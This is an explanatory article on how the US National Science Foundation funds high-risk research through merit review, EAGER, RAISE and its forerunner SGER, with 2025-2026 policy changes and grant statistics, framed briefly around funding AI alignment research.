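# NSF mechanisms for high-risk research (EAGER, RAISE, Ideas Lab and the Convergence Accelerator) and their use for AI safety

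## How NSF normally decides which research to fund

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency founded in 1950, funds research in nearly every field of science and engineering, mostly through grants to universities. Each year it receives more than 43,000 proposals for new projects and makes about 8,300 awards, according to its Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). NSF estimates that an average proposal takes 120 hours to prepare. Its staff choose among proposals through merit review, judging each on its scientific promise and its benefit to society, normally after asking outside experts for advice.

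NSF also has a few funding mechanisms for ideas that seem too new, too risky or too interdisciplinary for that process. EAGER (EArly-concept Grants for Exploratory Research) supports early work on untested ideas. RAISE (Research Advanced by Interdisciplinary Science and Engineering) supports projects that fall between existing programs. NSF staff may approve either kind of grant without outside review. At an Ideas Lab, researchers who mostly do not know one another spend several days forming teams and drafting projects. The Convergence Accelerator funds teams in phases as they work toward a practical result.

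Research on AI alignment tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Research on loss of control studies situations in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Both areas are young and cross disciplines, so they seem well suited to NSF's mechanisms for high-risk research. How much difference those mechanisms could make depends on how NSF normally decides which research to fund.

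### From submission to award

A university or other organization submits a proposal on behalf of its researchers, following the Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide (PAPPG), NSF's rulebook for applicants and grantees. The proposal goes to a program officer, the NSF scientist who manages a funding program and recommends which proposals to support. NSF returns some proposals without review because they break the rules on content or format. Under *Chapter II* of the PAPPG, which covers preparing proposals, NSF can return a proposal just because its font is too small.

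The program officer then picks the reviewers. Applicants may suggest reviewers and list people they would rather avoid, but the program officer decides. Some reviewers read a proposal alone and send in a written opinion, which NSF calls ad hoc review. Others serve on a panel of outside experts who discuss and rate competing proposals together.

Reviewers apply two criteria, intellectual merit (a project's potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). Under both, they also consider how far the project explores creative, original or "potentially transformative" concepts. NSF uses the last term for work that could change a field's concepts, methods or boundaries. Congress has written the two criteria into law, so NSF cannot drop them on its own authority, as the University of California (2026) pointed out in a formal comment to the agency. The National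 Science Board (2026), NSF's governing body, judged both criteria appropriate after a long study of merit review. Reviewers give each proposal a rating and written comments. NSF's *FAQ* on transformative research describes the comments as more informative than the score.

A panel's ranking is advisory. The program officer weighs it against the individual reviews, the budget and the mix of projects the program already supports, and then recommends an award or a rejection. Program officers have the "responsibility and authority", according to the same NSF page, to recommend proposals that a panel did not place near the top. A division director, who heads the unit that houses the program, normally gives the final scientific approval. That title has become less exact since NSF reorganized in December 2025. NSF turned the five divisions of its mathematical and physical sciences directorate into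 sections and split its computing directorate, which covers AI, into sections, including one named "Computing and AI Foundations". Finally, a grants officer checks the finances and the applicant's standing and issues the award. NSF commits no money before then, even if the program officer has been encouraging.

Review panels advise NSF staff, who make the decisions. A former official of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes in *A Crosswalk Between OMB and NSF Proposed Rules on Grantmaking* (2026) that federal agencies have always been free to fund a badly scored proposal or pass over a well scored one. Program officers recommend EAGER and RAISE grants just as they do ordinary ones, so these mechanisms mainly remove reviewers' advice rather than change who decides. The practical effect can still be considerable. A program officer who likes an odd idea that three reviewers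 have criticized in writing has to explain the disagreement to a superior, but an EAGER proposal may have no such reviews.

### Why panels may disfavor unusual ideas

Panels have a reputation for caution, and one reason may be that NSF funds only roughly one in five proposals. At that rate, a project needs broad enthusiasm, and a plausible objection from one panelist can be enough to keep it from being funded. Unusual ideas are easier to object to than sound extensions of known work. They tend to come with little preliminary data, they may contradict what reviewers believe, and few panelists know every field that an interdisciplinary project draws on. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, counts a preference for overly conservative research among the agency's problems. He also argues that there is no widely accepted, rigorous way to measure the quality of scientific output,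 which makes both the complaint and the proposed remedies hard to test. In its FAQ, NSF calls the complaint a common perception that "does not appear consistent with the experience at NSF".

NSF has recently moved toward its critics. When it released $1.5 billion in funding opportunities in August 2026, it mentioned pilot projects meant to bring forward unconventional proposals that might fail in "traditional consensus-driven review panels". It also urged researchers to make more use of its existing rapid, short-term grants and promised to test whether changes in review methods, proposal design, award length and funding speed lead to better science. The agency's acting head repeated the theme in a September 10 open letter, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026). A staff memo that month created an office for metascience, the study of how research and its funding work.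 *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* (Zhang, 2026) reported a cool reception.

The National Science Board had also been pushing for bolder research with high potential reward. When NSF announced the Board's report on merit review, it listed such research among the policy changes that the Board planned to pursue with the agency's leaders over the following year. *Research at Risk* (Koizumi, 2026), by a former White House science official, reports that the administration dismissed the entire Board in the spring of 2026.

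### Fewer reviewers since December 2025

NSF loosened its ordinary review process for practical reasons before any of these experiments began. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 had forced it to cancel panels and left a backlog of unreviewed proposals. Its workforce had shrunk, and it wanted to commit as much of its 2026 budget as possible by September 30, 2026. NSF's internal manual had called for at least three reviews or three reviewers unless the program officer justified an exception in writing. *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a December 1 staff memo from the director's office, lowered the minimum to two and removed the requirement for a written justification.

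A week later, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) added the change to the agency's public rules, but worded it in two ways. According to the notice's summary, a full proposal needs two reviewers, "one of which can be conducted internally by NSF staff". The rule text that follows calls for "at least two reviewers, which can be conducted internally by NSF staff". Taken literally, the second wording lets NSF employees supply both reviews, so an ordinary proposal could be funded without outside review.

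The staff memo supports the stricter version. NSF told employees that an "internal review may substitute for one of the two required reviews," but only in rare cases where a program officer has tried and failed to get two external reviews. McKenzie (2026) likewise reported in *NSF changes grant review requirements* that in some cases only one reviewer has to come from outside NSF. NSF very probably intended to allow only one internal review, but the rulebook uses the looser wording.

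The change is substantial even on the stricter reading. The internal reviewer may be the program officer who handles the proposal, so one person can write one of the two reviews and then recommend the award. Program officers may also now recommend an award based on individual reviews alone, without a panel discussion. Previously, they could skip the discussion only for weak proposals. NSF has also removed panelists' right to ask to discuss a proposal that the program officer had set aside. When a panel does meet, its summary should normally be no more than five sentences long, and it does not count as one of the two reviews.

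These changes make an ordinary grant more like an EAGER. At the extreme, NSF can now fund an ordinary proposal with one outside review and no panel. NSF says external review remains a hallmark of its process, and the memo doesn't require program officers to forgo it. But the agency also told staff that every funding opportunity intended for external review should advertise internal review as an option, which gives program officers considerable discretion. Having fewer reviewers may help an unconventional idea, since fewer people can object, but it also gives a single hostile review more weight than it had among three or four.

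### Senior approval under Executive Order 14332

By contrast, a second change adds a layer of review above the program officer. Executive Order 14332, "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking", which President Trump signed in August 2025, directs agencies to have senior appointees review discretionary grants for consistency with agency priorities and the national interest. In the resulting process at NSF, described in the December 2025 staff memo, the division director concurs with an award recommendation, the Chief Science Officer gives final approval, and the file then goes to the grants office. Under NSF's December 2025 reorganization, the Chief Science Officer also supervises the leaders of the agency's directorates, according to AERA's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria* (2026).

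The sentence about the Chief Science Officer comes in a passage on conference and workshop grants of up to $200,000, which NSF exempts from external review. At least those grants, then, still need senior approval. EAGER and RAISE proposals presumably do too. If so, an applicant with an unusual idea can avoid the panel but still needs the consent of an official several levels above the program officer. That official may know little about the field and has a mandate to consider the administration's priorities.

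In May 2026, OMB proposed turning this kind of review into binding regulation for all federal grants. The *Crosswalk* quotes the central provisions, under which senior appointees would have to check that awards "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" and could not "routinely defer to the recommendations of others". Peer review would remain advisory, as it already is at NSF, but the advice would go to senior appointees, who would also have to weigh the President's priorities.

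### The draft Guidance on Financial Assistance

In December 2025, NSF postponed the edition of the PAPPG it had planned for the 2026 fiscal year because the executive order required OMB to rewrite the government-wide grant rules first. On June 24, 2026, NSF published a draft replacement for comment, called the Guidance on Financial Assistance, which splits the manual into guides by topic. According to a July presentation by NSF (2026), staff built the draft on an earlier PAPPG revision and added some of OMB's proposed changes.

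NSF's summary of the draft lists "no significant changes" to merit review. Critics disagreed, mostly because the draft requires a program officer's recommendation to be "approved by the NSF leadership official" before it reaches the grants office. The University of California objected that NSF had not defined this official, so readers could not tell whether the phrase describes the existing division-level approval or a new political review. Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, took it to mean senior-leadership review in line with the executive order. Koizumi wrote that a political appointee would have to approve every award. He added that NSF had no political appointees left after its director resigned in 2025, so the task would presumably fall to White House officials.

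The *Crosswalk* found no mention of senior appointees or presidential priorities in NSF's draft. Those provisions are in OMB's proposed rule, which would bind NSF directly once final, regardless of what NSF's own guide says. Withdrawing NSF's draft would therefore not remove the prospect of political review. Tonko (2026) and other members of the House of Representatives based their objection on the same connection between OMB's rule and NSF. Neely (2026), in *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*, reported that the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology accepted that some senior review might stay but asked NSF to confine it to legal eligibility and documented integrity concerns.

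It is not certain that the draft keeps EAGER, RAISE and the Ideas Lab, which the current PAPPG lists as proposal types. The University of California compared the draft with the current rules and identified two mechanisms that NSF would remove. These are Special Creativity Extensions, which let successful grantees pursue adventurous, high-risk opportunities that arise during their work, and Accomplishment-Based Renewals, which give researchers with strong records a shorter path to further funding. The university did not list EAGER, RAISE or the Ideas Lab with them, but it cautioned that it had not addressed every proposed change. NSF's call in August for greater use of its short-term grants also suggests that it does not plan to abolish EAGER. This evidence is indirect, and it is weaker for RAISE and the Ideas Lab.

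The draft has not replaced the PAPPG, so applicants in December 2026 still work under the 2024 edition, PAPPG 24-1, with its later supplements. The comment period on the draft closed on August 24, 2026. NSF had promised another 30-day round before finishing the text and hoped to issue it in the early to middle part of fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. On November 17, van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that the agency had backed away from its plan to match OMB's proposal.

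### The mechanisms compared

The limits below are as of December 2026, except those for the Convergence Accelerator, which come from past rounds. NSF raised the EAGER ceiling from $300,000 in the December 2025 notice. In every row, "decides" means that program officers make a recommendation, which still needs approval higher up and a check by the grants office.

| Mechanism | Who decides | Is outside review required? | Maximum sum | Maximum duration |
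|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research proposal | Program officer, after reviews and usually a panel | Yes; two reviews, one of which may be internal on the stricter reading of the rule | Varies by funding opportunity | Varies; usually up to five years |
| EAGER | Program officer, who must first approve a short Concept Outline | No | $400,000 in total | Two years |
| RAISE | Program officers from at least two programs, who must first approve a Concept Outline | No | $1 million in total | Five years |
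| Ideas Lab | Program officers, advised by outside experts who attend the workshop | Yes, through those experts | Varies by call | Varies by call |
| Convergence Accelerator | Program officers, after a competition at each phase | Yes | Up to $1 million in phase 1 and $5 million in phase 2 | About one year, then two to three years |

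## Small Grants for Exploratory Research, the forerunner of EAGER

From fiscal 1990 until early 2009, program officers across NSF could fund untested ideas through Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER, nicknamed "sugar"). As with EAGER, these grants did not require outside review. An evaluation that NSF commissioned in the program's last years gives some early evidence on how program officers use such freedom.

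### From an engineering pilot to the whole agency

In 1980 a task force of NSF's Advisory Council studied "highly creative or innovative" proposals that ran a high risk of failure. Marc Rothenberg, NSF's historian, recounts its findings in Robohub's *Funding high risk proposals at the National Science Foundation* (2013). The task force found that such proposals were hard to fund because peer reviewers were conservative and program officers were reluctant to pay for a probable failure while turning away proposals that would probably succeed. Most of its suggestions were ways to encourage program officers to use their own discretion, but NSF adopted none of its suggestions at the time.

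The Engineering Directorate made the first attempt with a pilot called Expedited Awards for Novel Research, which encouraged program officers to fund innovative research without peer review. The directorate's head, Nam Suh, thought a few failed grants were unavoidable when funding such research. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) dates the pilot to 1987, but it may have started earlier, since Rothenberg puts it in the mid-1980s and cites an NSF press release from December 1985.

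In January 1989 NSF's director, Erich Bloch, called for an evaluation of the pilot. A brief assessment concluded that its projects would have fared badly in peer review, often because nobody had developed or tested the underlying concepts enough. An outside panel then recommended a similar mechanism for the whole agency. Bloch took the idea to the National Science Board in May and authorized SGER in a staff memo that August. He expected it to speed up decisions, reduce paperwork and attract researchers who would not otherwise bring risky ideas to NSF.

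SGER dealt directly with only one of the two obstacles from 1980. It removed conservative reviewers from the decision, but program officers still had to choose between risky ideas and safer ones.

### How the grants worked

SGER had no budget of its own. Any program officer could make an award from a program's existing money if the division director agreed and SGER awards took no more than 5% of the program's annual budget. In the early years, grants were nonrenewable and limited to $50,000, and applications ran two to five pages, according to Seiken's *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*.

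NSF raised the grant ceiling from $100,000 to $200,000 in September 2003, according to its *FY 2005 Report on the NSF Merit Review System* (2006). Wagner and Alexander instead describe an increase from $200,000 to $400,000, which is probably a mistake. Grants could last up to two years.

NSF's guidelines named five kinds of suitable work:

- preliminary work on untested and novel ideas
- ventures into emerging research areas
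- new expertise or new approaches applied to an established topic
- urgent work, such as collecting data after a disaster
- similar efforts likely to bring about rapid and innovative advances

These categories overlap and leave out very little. In practice, the program officer's judgment mattered more than the wording. Most awards began with a conversation. Sometimes the researcher approached the program officer, and sometimes the program officer suggested an SGER to someone with an interesting idea. Program officers could also convert a regular proposal into an SGER if they saw merit in it but expected it to fail peer review, though NSF staff told the evaluators that this seemed to happen rarely. More often, program officers advised a researcher to write a short new proposal around the promising part of one that a panel had declined or seemed likely to decline. NSF also issued occasional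 calls for SGER proposals, which several staff members reviewed together.

This informal screening explains why so many formal applications succeeded. NSF funded 69% of SGER proposals in fiscal 1993 and 86% in fiscal 2000, according to its *FY 2000 Report on the NSF Merit Review System*, which linked the rise to applicants increasingly contacting a program officer first. In fiscal 2005, NSF funded 76% of SGER proposals, compared with 23% of all competitively reviewed proposals. Someone seeking an SGER grant had a lower chance than 76%, by an unknown amount, because the figure excludes people whom program officers discouraged from applying.

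### How little of their allowance program officers used

Wagner and Alexander count 4,972 SGER awards worth $284 million over the life of the scheme. They give the average grant as about $54,000, but their totals work out at about $57,000. They also say the scheme ran for 16 years and ended in 2006, whereas NSF's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, the agency's official justification for surveying grantees, covers the 18 fiscal years from 1990 through 2007. All of NSF's divisions used SGER. Two engineering divisions and the computing directorate's Information and Intelligent Systems division, whose field includes AI, were among the heaviest users.

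In fiscal 2000, NSF program officers could commit up to 5% of the research and education budget to SGER awards, but they committed only about 0.6%. In fiscal 2005 the share was about 0.5%, or $27 million across 387 awards. NSF had 400 program officers at the time, so each made about one SGER award a year on average.

Wagner and Alexander conclude that program officers underused SGERs and suggest that NSF may not have rewarded them for taking risks. The underuse is the best-supported finding in their study, since it rests on NSF's own spending records. But the average SGER in fiscal 2005 was about $70,000, so reaching the ceiling of 5% of the budget would have taken nearly 3,900 of them, in a year when NSF made 6,231 competitive research awards altogether. Program officers could hardly have reached that ceiling, though they could have made several times as many awards as they did.

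Their reasons are less certain. The evaluators' explanation, that staff had little to gain from risk, fits the second obstacle that the 1980 task force had identified. Every SGER used money that could have gone to a reviewed proposal. In fiscal 2005, NSF declined proposals requesting a total of close to $1.8 billion that were rated at least as high as the average funded proposal. A program officer who funded an unreviewed SGER proposal was therefore often passing over work that reviewers had praised.

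Researchers may also have asked for too few grants. Seiken wrote that SGER was still not widely known. In fiscal 2000 NSF received 317 SGER proposals and funded 272 of them, so approving every one would have added only 45 grants. But program officers encouraged some researchers to apply and steered others away, so the low count could reflect a lack of interest among researchers or among program officers. Use increased under EAGER, which accounted for 1.2% of NSF's spending in fiscal 2016 (National Science Foundation, 2017), so demand was probably not the main limit.

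### The SRI International evaluation

NSF hired SRI International, a nonprofit research company, to study SGER between 2007 and 2009, at an estimated cost of $560,000. Wagner and Alexander led the study and later published it as a journal article. They asked whether SGER projects differed in kind from ordinary NSF projects, and whether some produced transformative results that one would not expect from ordinary grants.

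The team interviewed 20 NSF program managers and tested a questionnaire on 10 grantees. In spring 2008 it sent a web survey to more than 4,000 people and got an 80% response rate, which is very high for this kind of survey. Wagner and Alexander call everyone surveyed a grantee, but NSF's plan for the study lists 3,778 grantees and 580 applicants who had never won an SGER, so the survey probably went to both groups. The team also analyzed publications, citations and patents.

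The evaluators expected about 10% of projects to have significant outcomes and about 1% to have spectacular ones. They say they based these figures on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's theory of science, in which rare revolutions interrupt long periods of normal research. Kuhn's theory includes no percentages, so the figures are educated guesses.

#### Why researchers applied

More than 1,000 grantees rated at least one of four fears about review panels as "extremely important" in their decision to apply. The fears were that reviewers would find the idea too risky, too new to understand or too controversial, or would reject it for contradicting accepted views. Wagner and Alexander give this group as 25% of those surveyed, but if about 80% of the grantees responded, 1,000 people would be closer to a third of those who answered.

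A sizable minority, then, used SGER to avoid a panel that they expected to be hostile. Others may have chosen it for convenience. The questionnaire, SRI International's *Survey of SGER Principal Investigators*, also offered reasons such as the short application, the need for a quick decision and the need for only a small sum, but Wagner and Alexander do not report how many people chose those. SRI also asked whether grantees had already had a regular proposal on the same topic declined. The answers would have been better evidence than grantees' opinions of what a panel might have done, but Wagner and Alexander do not report them either.

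#### What the grants produced

Fifty-three percent of grantees said they had developed new techniques, research tools or instruments, and 25% had modified existing ones. NSF staff also often named new tools among the most notable results. Thirty-five percent of grantees said their project had contributed to knowledge on a topic of public interest, most commonly climate and the environment, disasters or national security. Several had shown that an idea would not work, which Wagner and Alexander reasonably count as a contribution. The evaluators had expected the grants to help train students, but they found little of this because projects were too short for researchers to recruit students and finish the work.

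The most common result was another proposal, with two-thirds of respondents having used their first SGER project as the basis for a regular proposal or planning to do so. About 17% of this group had not submitted one yet. Among those who had, 73% had won an award, 18% had not and 9% were still waiting. These figures imply that roughly 40% of all respondents went on to win a larger, reviewed grant.

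The 73% isn't directly comparable with NSF's overall success rate of 23% in fiscal 2005. SRI asked grantees whether any of their follow-on proposals had succeeded, at NSF or with any other funder, so someone who failed four times and then succeeded would count as a success. NSF's rate counts every proposal separately. SRI's result does show that many SGER projects led to work that ordinary reviewers were willing to fund, but not that the SGER made the difference, because program officers may have picked researchers who would have done well anyway.

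SRI also asked grantees whether they agreed that, without the award, they would not have pursued the research at all, or would have pursued similar research much later. Wagner and Alexander don't report the answers, which are probably the most useful information missing from their article.

The citation evidence comes from a favorable sample, because the evaluators started with projects whose leaders reported highly cited work and checked a random selection of those. The seven papers listed in the article had between 38 and 342 direct citations each. The evaluators also counted citations to the papers that had cited them, which raised the totals to between 374 and 14,063. A single popular article that mentions the original in passing can account for much of such a total. The figures show that some SGER projects led to influential papers, but they don't measure how often this happened.

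### Nanopores for reading DNA

The article's most striking example is nanopores, holes a few billionths of a meter wide. When a voltage pulls a strand of DNA or RNA through a nanopore in a membrane, the strand partly blocks the current of ions flowing through the hole. Researchers can detect the molecule from the drop in current and estimate its length from how long the drop lasts. If each of DNA's building blocks affects the current differently, the same device could in principle read their sequence.

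Two researchers began exploring nanopores as detectors of genetic material in the early 1990s. The lead researcher applied for an SGER to fund some of his work with a postdoctoral researcher. In 1994 the idea was new and untried, and no refereed paper had suggested using nanopores to sequence DNA. The project also required knowledge of chemistry and physics. The NSF program manager recognized that success could cut the time and cost of sequencing by "several orders of magnitude".

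The two researchers and a colleague from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, showed that they could build a membrane with nanopores that detected RNA and DNA and measured the length of the molecules. Researchers in fields as distant as materials science and mathematics cited their paper, and further grants followed through ordinary peer review. When SRI wrote its report, scientists hoped that the method would cut the cost of sequencing a mammalian genome from $100,000 or more to below $1,000. (Wagner and Alexander write "gene", evidently a slip for "genome".) Nanopore sequencers have since become commercial products.

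This is very close to what Bloch had in mind. An idea with no literature behind it received a small grant, and the researchers produced a demonstration that conventional reviewers could then judge. Wagner and Alexander do not say how large the grant was or whether a panel had ever rejected the idea. The researchers had started before they applied, and the SGER covered only part of the work. The grant may have been decisive, or it may have brought forward a result that other money would soon have paid for.

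In another of the article's cases, a researcher named Robinson suspected that gene activity in honeybees' brains influenced how the bees behaved in the colony. He had no experimental basis for the idea and no access to genomics technology, and he wondered why nobody had tried the experiment. He also believed that funders of genome research would not consider the honeybee a suitable organism. A review panel could easily have shared his doubts. The SGER helped him link the bees' daily rhythms to changes in a gene called *period*, and his later work helped found sociogenomics, the study of how genes and social behavior affect each other.

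SRI picked these cases for their success. Its analysts started with projects that the grantee or the program officer considered likely to have a transformative impact, preferred awards made before 2002 so that results had time to appear, and then looked for evidence of that impact. This is a sensible way to find good examples, but it leaves out projects that looked just as promising to program officers at the time and failed, so the cases cannot show how good program officers were at choosing.

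### Did program officers still play it safe?

Wagner and Alexander argue that SGER succeeded too often. They report that more than 10% of awards produced transformative results, and compare this with a 2007 National Academies report that, by their account, expected about 3% of research projects to be transformative. They infer that program officers remained risk-averse and kept choosing projects that were likely to succeed.

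The 10% figure is doubtful. The article describes these results as "creating whole new fields of scientific inquiry", which, taken literally, would mean that nearly 500 small grants each helped to create a new field in under two decades. Elsewhere it refers more loosely to transformative results. If the 10% covers outcomes that were merely significant, it matches what the evaluators had expected.

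They also do not say how they arrived at the number. It may come from a survey question that asked whether the grantee's idea, "including subsequent work done by other people", had led to anything transformative. People tend to judge their own ideas generously, and this wording let them claim credit for other people's work as well. However, the timing of the survey could have lowered the figure. The National Science Board's *Enhancing Support of Transformative Research at the National Science Foundation* (2007) points out that most transformative research is recognized as transformative only long after it is completed, and some grantees in the 2008 survey had received their awards only a year or two earlier.

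Even an accurate 10% would be weak evidence of how cautious program officers were. Suppose one program officer funds 100 projects, of which 10 change their fields and 90 produce nothing. A second officer also funds 100 and gets 10 breakthroughs, but the other 90 yield solid, publishable results. Both have a transformative rate of 10%, although the first took far more risk. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know how many projects failed, and Wagner and Alexander give no failure rate. A cautious program officer would choose modest extensions of known work, which should produce few failures and few breakthroughs, so a high rate of breakthroughs suggests, if anything, skill or luck.

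The comparison with 3% does not help much either, because the evaluators present that figure as an expectation rather than a measured rate. They did not ask researchers with ordinary NSF grants the same question, and those researchers might also have said that 10% of their projects were transformative. Wagner and Alexander wrote that the lack of control groups ruled out an experimental design, but NSF had planned to survey the 580 unsuccessful applicants about whether they had pursued their ideas anyway and with what results. The article does not mention this survey. The comparison would have been imperfect, since program officers had presumably turned down the weaker ideas, but better than none. Later evaluations of other schemes did use comparison groups. For Technopolis' *Evaluation of the ESRC Transformative Research Scheme*, a study of a British program, senior academics compared successful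 and unsuccessful applications without knowing which were which, and NIH (2021) compared its Transformative Research Awards with other types of grant.

Wagner and Alexander's argument also has an internal tension. They treat SGER's successes as some support for the view that NSF's panels were too conservative, which makes sense only if panels would have rejected the successful projects. But if program officers were choosing safe projects, panels would presumably have funded many of them.

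For most of the scheme's life, NSF did not ask program officers to look for transformative research. According to *The Promise and Perils of Transformative Research*, the guidelines before 2004 referred only to "ventures into emerging research areas", and NSF added "and potentially transformative" later. The evaluation therefore judged many awards by an aim NSF adopted after making them.

Program officers seem to have been cautious in one respect, since they made few SGER awards. The evaluation cannot show whether they were also cautious in choosing among the ideas that reached them.

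### Replacement by EAGER and RAPID in 2009

NSF replaced SGER in January 2009, not in 2007 as Wagner and Alexander say. NSF's report on merit review for fiscal 2016 gives the January date and notes that the agency made awards of both the old and new types during fiscal 2009. Rothenberg also gives 2009. The mistake may come from the National Science Board's report, which appeared in May 2007. The Board shared the worry about cautious panels and added that researchers hesitated to send NSF radical ideas when so few proposals succeeded. The work of the Board and a staff task force led NSF to redesign its small grants.

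NSF split SGER in two, as its *GPG Summary of Significant Changes* explains. Grants for Rapid Response Research (RAPID) took over work on disasters and other urgent events, with a limit of $200,000 and one year. EAGER took over exploratory work, with an initial limit of $300,000 and two years. Both needed only internal review.

The split also made the figures easier to interpret. Wagner and Alexander state that urgent projects never exceeded 5% of a year's SGER awards, but they also count 220 grants with "Katrina" in the title, after the hurricane of August 2005. NSF made only 387 SGER awards in fiscal 2005, so the hurricane must have pushed the share well above 5% for at least a year. Those grants were urgent but not necessarily risky, so exploratory research received even less than SGER's 0.5% or 0.6% of the budget, and its share grew more under EAGER than the raw percentages indicate.

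## EAGER: exploratory grants approved by program officers

The PAPPG reserves EAGER for early work on "untested, but potentially transformative" ideas, such as radically different approaches or unusual combinations of disciplines. A researcher has to persuade only one program officer, apart from the officials who sign off on the award.

### From Concept Outline to decision

The researcher first sends a Concept Outline to a program officer who covers the field. NSF accepts outlines by email or through ProSPCT, an online tool that requires only an account with Login.gov, the federal government's sign-in service. The program officer replies by email to say whether the researcher may submit a full proposal. The researcher must upload the approval email with the proposal.

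Officially, the outline helps NSF decide whether a project suits EAGER. The program officer probably also considers whether the project is worth funding, since inviting a proposal the program won't fund wastes the applicant's time and NSF's. Much of the selection may therefore happen before NSF has a formal proposal to record.

The full proposal has a project description of at most eight pages, compared with 15 for an ordinary one. The researcher must use it to explain why the work suits EAGER and does not fit NSF's existing programs. The rest of the application, including the budget and biographical sketches, follows the usual rules. The title must begin with "EAGER:", which makes these grants easy to find in NSF's public award database.

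Explaining why a project does not fit existing programs puts the applicant in an awkward position, because EAGER, like SGER, has no budget of its own and the program officer has to take the money from one of those programs. The best response is probably to argue that the topic belongs in the program but the approach is too untested to compete with its usual proposals.

NSF staff then conduct an internal merit review, using the same criteria of intellectual merit and broader impacts that outside reviewers apply. The program officer may consult outside experts but has to tell the applicant. An award then needs the usual approvals.

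Researchers cannot ask NSF to reconsider a rejected EAGER proposal, though for most ordinary proposals they can ask the agency to check whether it handled the rejection fairly. They can still rework the idea as an ordinary proposal, but without outside reviews they may have little written criticism to learn from.

NSF can give an EAGER project more time without more money, and it considers requests for supplementary funds under its standard policies. Staff can approve the first grant without outside review, but a researcher who wants to renew it must submit a renewal proposal for full external merit review. That seems a sensible point to consult outside experts, because by then the researcher should have results for them to judge.

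### What an EAGER cannot pay for

The PAPPG prohibits using EAGER for planning grants, collecting preliminary data, services to NSF, or projects that would suit an ordinary proposal.

The ban on ordinary projects is meant to stop researchers from using EAGER as a shortcut, but it is hard to enforce because the program officer has to guess how a panel would have rated a proposal it never saw. A researcher who mainly wants a quick decision has a reason to present the work as more radical than it is, and a program officer who likes the project has little reason to object.

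The ban on collecting preliminary data is more surprising, because SGER had welcomed preliminary work and its most common result was a larger proposal. Whether an experiment counts as collecting preliminary data seems to depend on its purpose. A biologist who wants to find out whether a fungus can seal cracks in concrete is testing an idea. If she already has good reason to think it can, and wants six months of measurements to strengthen a grant application, she is collecting preliminary data. The experiments could be identical, and a successful EAGER usually produces data its leader can use in the next application, so the rule probably changes how applicants describe their projects more than it changes the projects.

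NSF has a separate proposal type for planning, which, like EAGER, needs only internal review. In December 2025, NSF doubled the limit on planning grants to $200,000 a year for up to two years. A planning grant can now be as large as an EAGER, so applicants have no financial reason to present planning as exploratory research.

### What $400,000 buys

NSF raised the EAGER limit from $300,000 to $400,000 for awards made on or after December 8, 2025, citing the needs of researchers. The main text of the PAPPG still shows the old figure because NSF made the change in a separate notice, which takes precedence.

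The old limit dated from 2009. US consumer prices rose by roughly half between then and 2025, so the limit would need to be about $450,000 to match its original purchasing power. The increase restored about two-thirds of the purchasing power lost.

A grant of $400,000 doesn't give the researcher $400,000 to spend, because the limit includes indirect costs, or overhead. These are what a university charges for buildings, administration and other shared expenses, usually as a percentage of the project's direct costs. Suppose the rate is 55% and applies to all direct costs. Then:

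direct costs = $400,000 ÷ 1.55 ≈ $258,000

The university receives about $142,000 for overhead, and the researcher has about $129,000 a year for two years. Under the old limit, the researcher would have had about $97,000 a year. Researchers usually get a little more than these figures, because universities do not charge overhead on some costs, such as student tuition and expensive equipment. If $40,000 of the direct costs were exempt, the researcher would have about $272,000 over the two years.

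A researcher could use $129,000 a year to pay one postdoctoral researcher, with some money left for travel and computing, or to support one or two graduate students. This is too little to build a research group, but the annual rate is not especially low for NSF. Including overhead, a full-size EAGER now pays $200,000 a year. *Merit Review Process* (Rissi, 2023), NSF's yearly digest of review statistics, reports that the average research grant paid about $198,000 a year in fiscal 2021. Ordinary grants last longer, three years on average, so they typically total about $600,000.

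Few applicants should count on the maximum, because NSF says it sizes each EAGER to fit the project and to be comparable with other grants in the area. Unless program officers set aside more money, larger EAGERs mean fewer awards. A program with $6 million for EAGERs could make 20 awards at the old maximum but only 15 at the new one. That is a drawback when most of the ideas are likely to fail and the aim is to try many of them.

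### How often NSF uses EAGER

NSF made 2,024 EAGER awards from fiscal 2017 through fiscal 2021. The proposal and award counts below come from Rissi, who does not report what the awards cost. The last column shows the most they could have cost before supplements, with every grant at the $300,000 limit then in force.

| Fiscal year | EAGER proposals | EAGER awards | Award rate | Share of all competitive NSF awards | Maximum possible cost |
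|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 681 | 493 | 72% | 4.3% | $148 million |
| 2018 | 666 | 498 | 75% | 4.3% | $149 million |
| 2019 | 454 | 323 | 71% | 2.9% | $97 million |
| 2020 | 510 | 427 | 84% | 3.5% | $128 million |
| 2021 | 375 | 283 | 75% | 2.5% | $85 million |

EAGER awards fell by 43% between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2021, while NSF's competitive awards as a whole fell by 3%. EAGER proposals fell almost exactly as fast as EAGER awards, so program officers did not become stricter with the proposals they received. Either fewer researchers approached the officers with ideas or the officers encouraged fewer to apply. The pandemic may have contributed by disrupting laboratories and the informal conversations that lead to an EAGER, but the numbers had already dropped sharply in fiscal 2019.

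EAGER's share of spending must have fallen too. Even at their maximum cost of $85 million, the fiscal 2021 awards would have taken only 1.0% of the $8.5 billion that NSF committed to research and education that year, down from 1.2% in fiscal 2016. The true share was probably about 0.6%, the same as SGER's in fiscal 2000. In fiscal 2016, 1.2% of NSF's budget was roughly $90 million, or about $180,000 per award if NSF made about as many EAGER awards that year as in fiscal 2017. At that average, the 283 awards of fiscal 2021 would have cost about $51 million. The 0.6% estimate combines figures from different years and could easily be off by a quarter, but the 1.0% maximum is much firmer.

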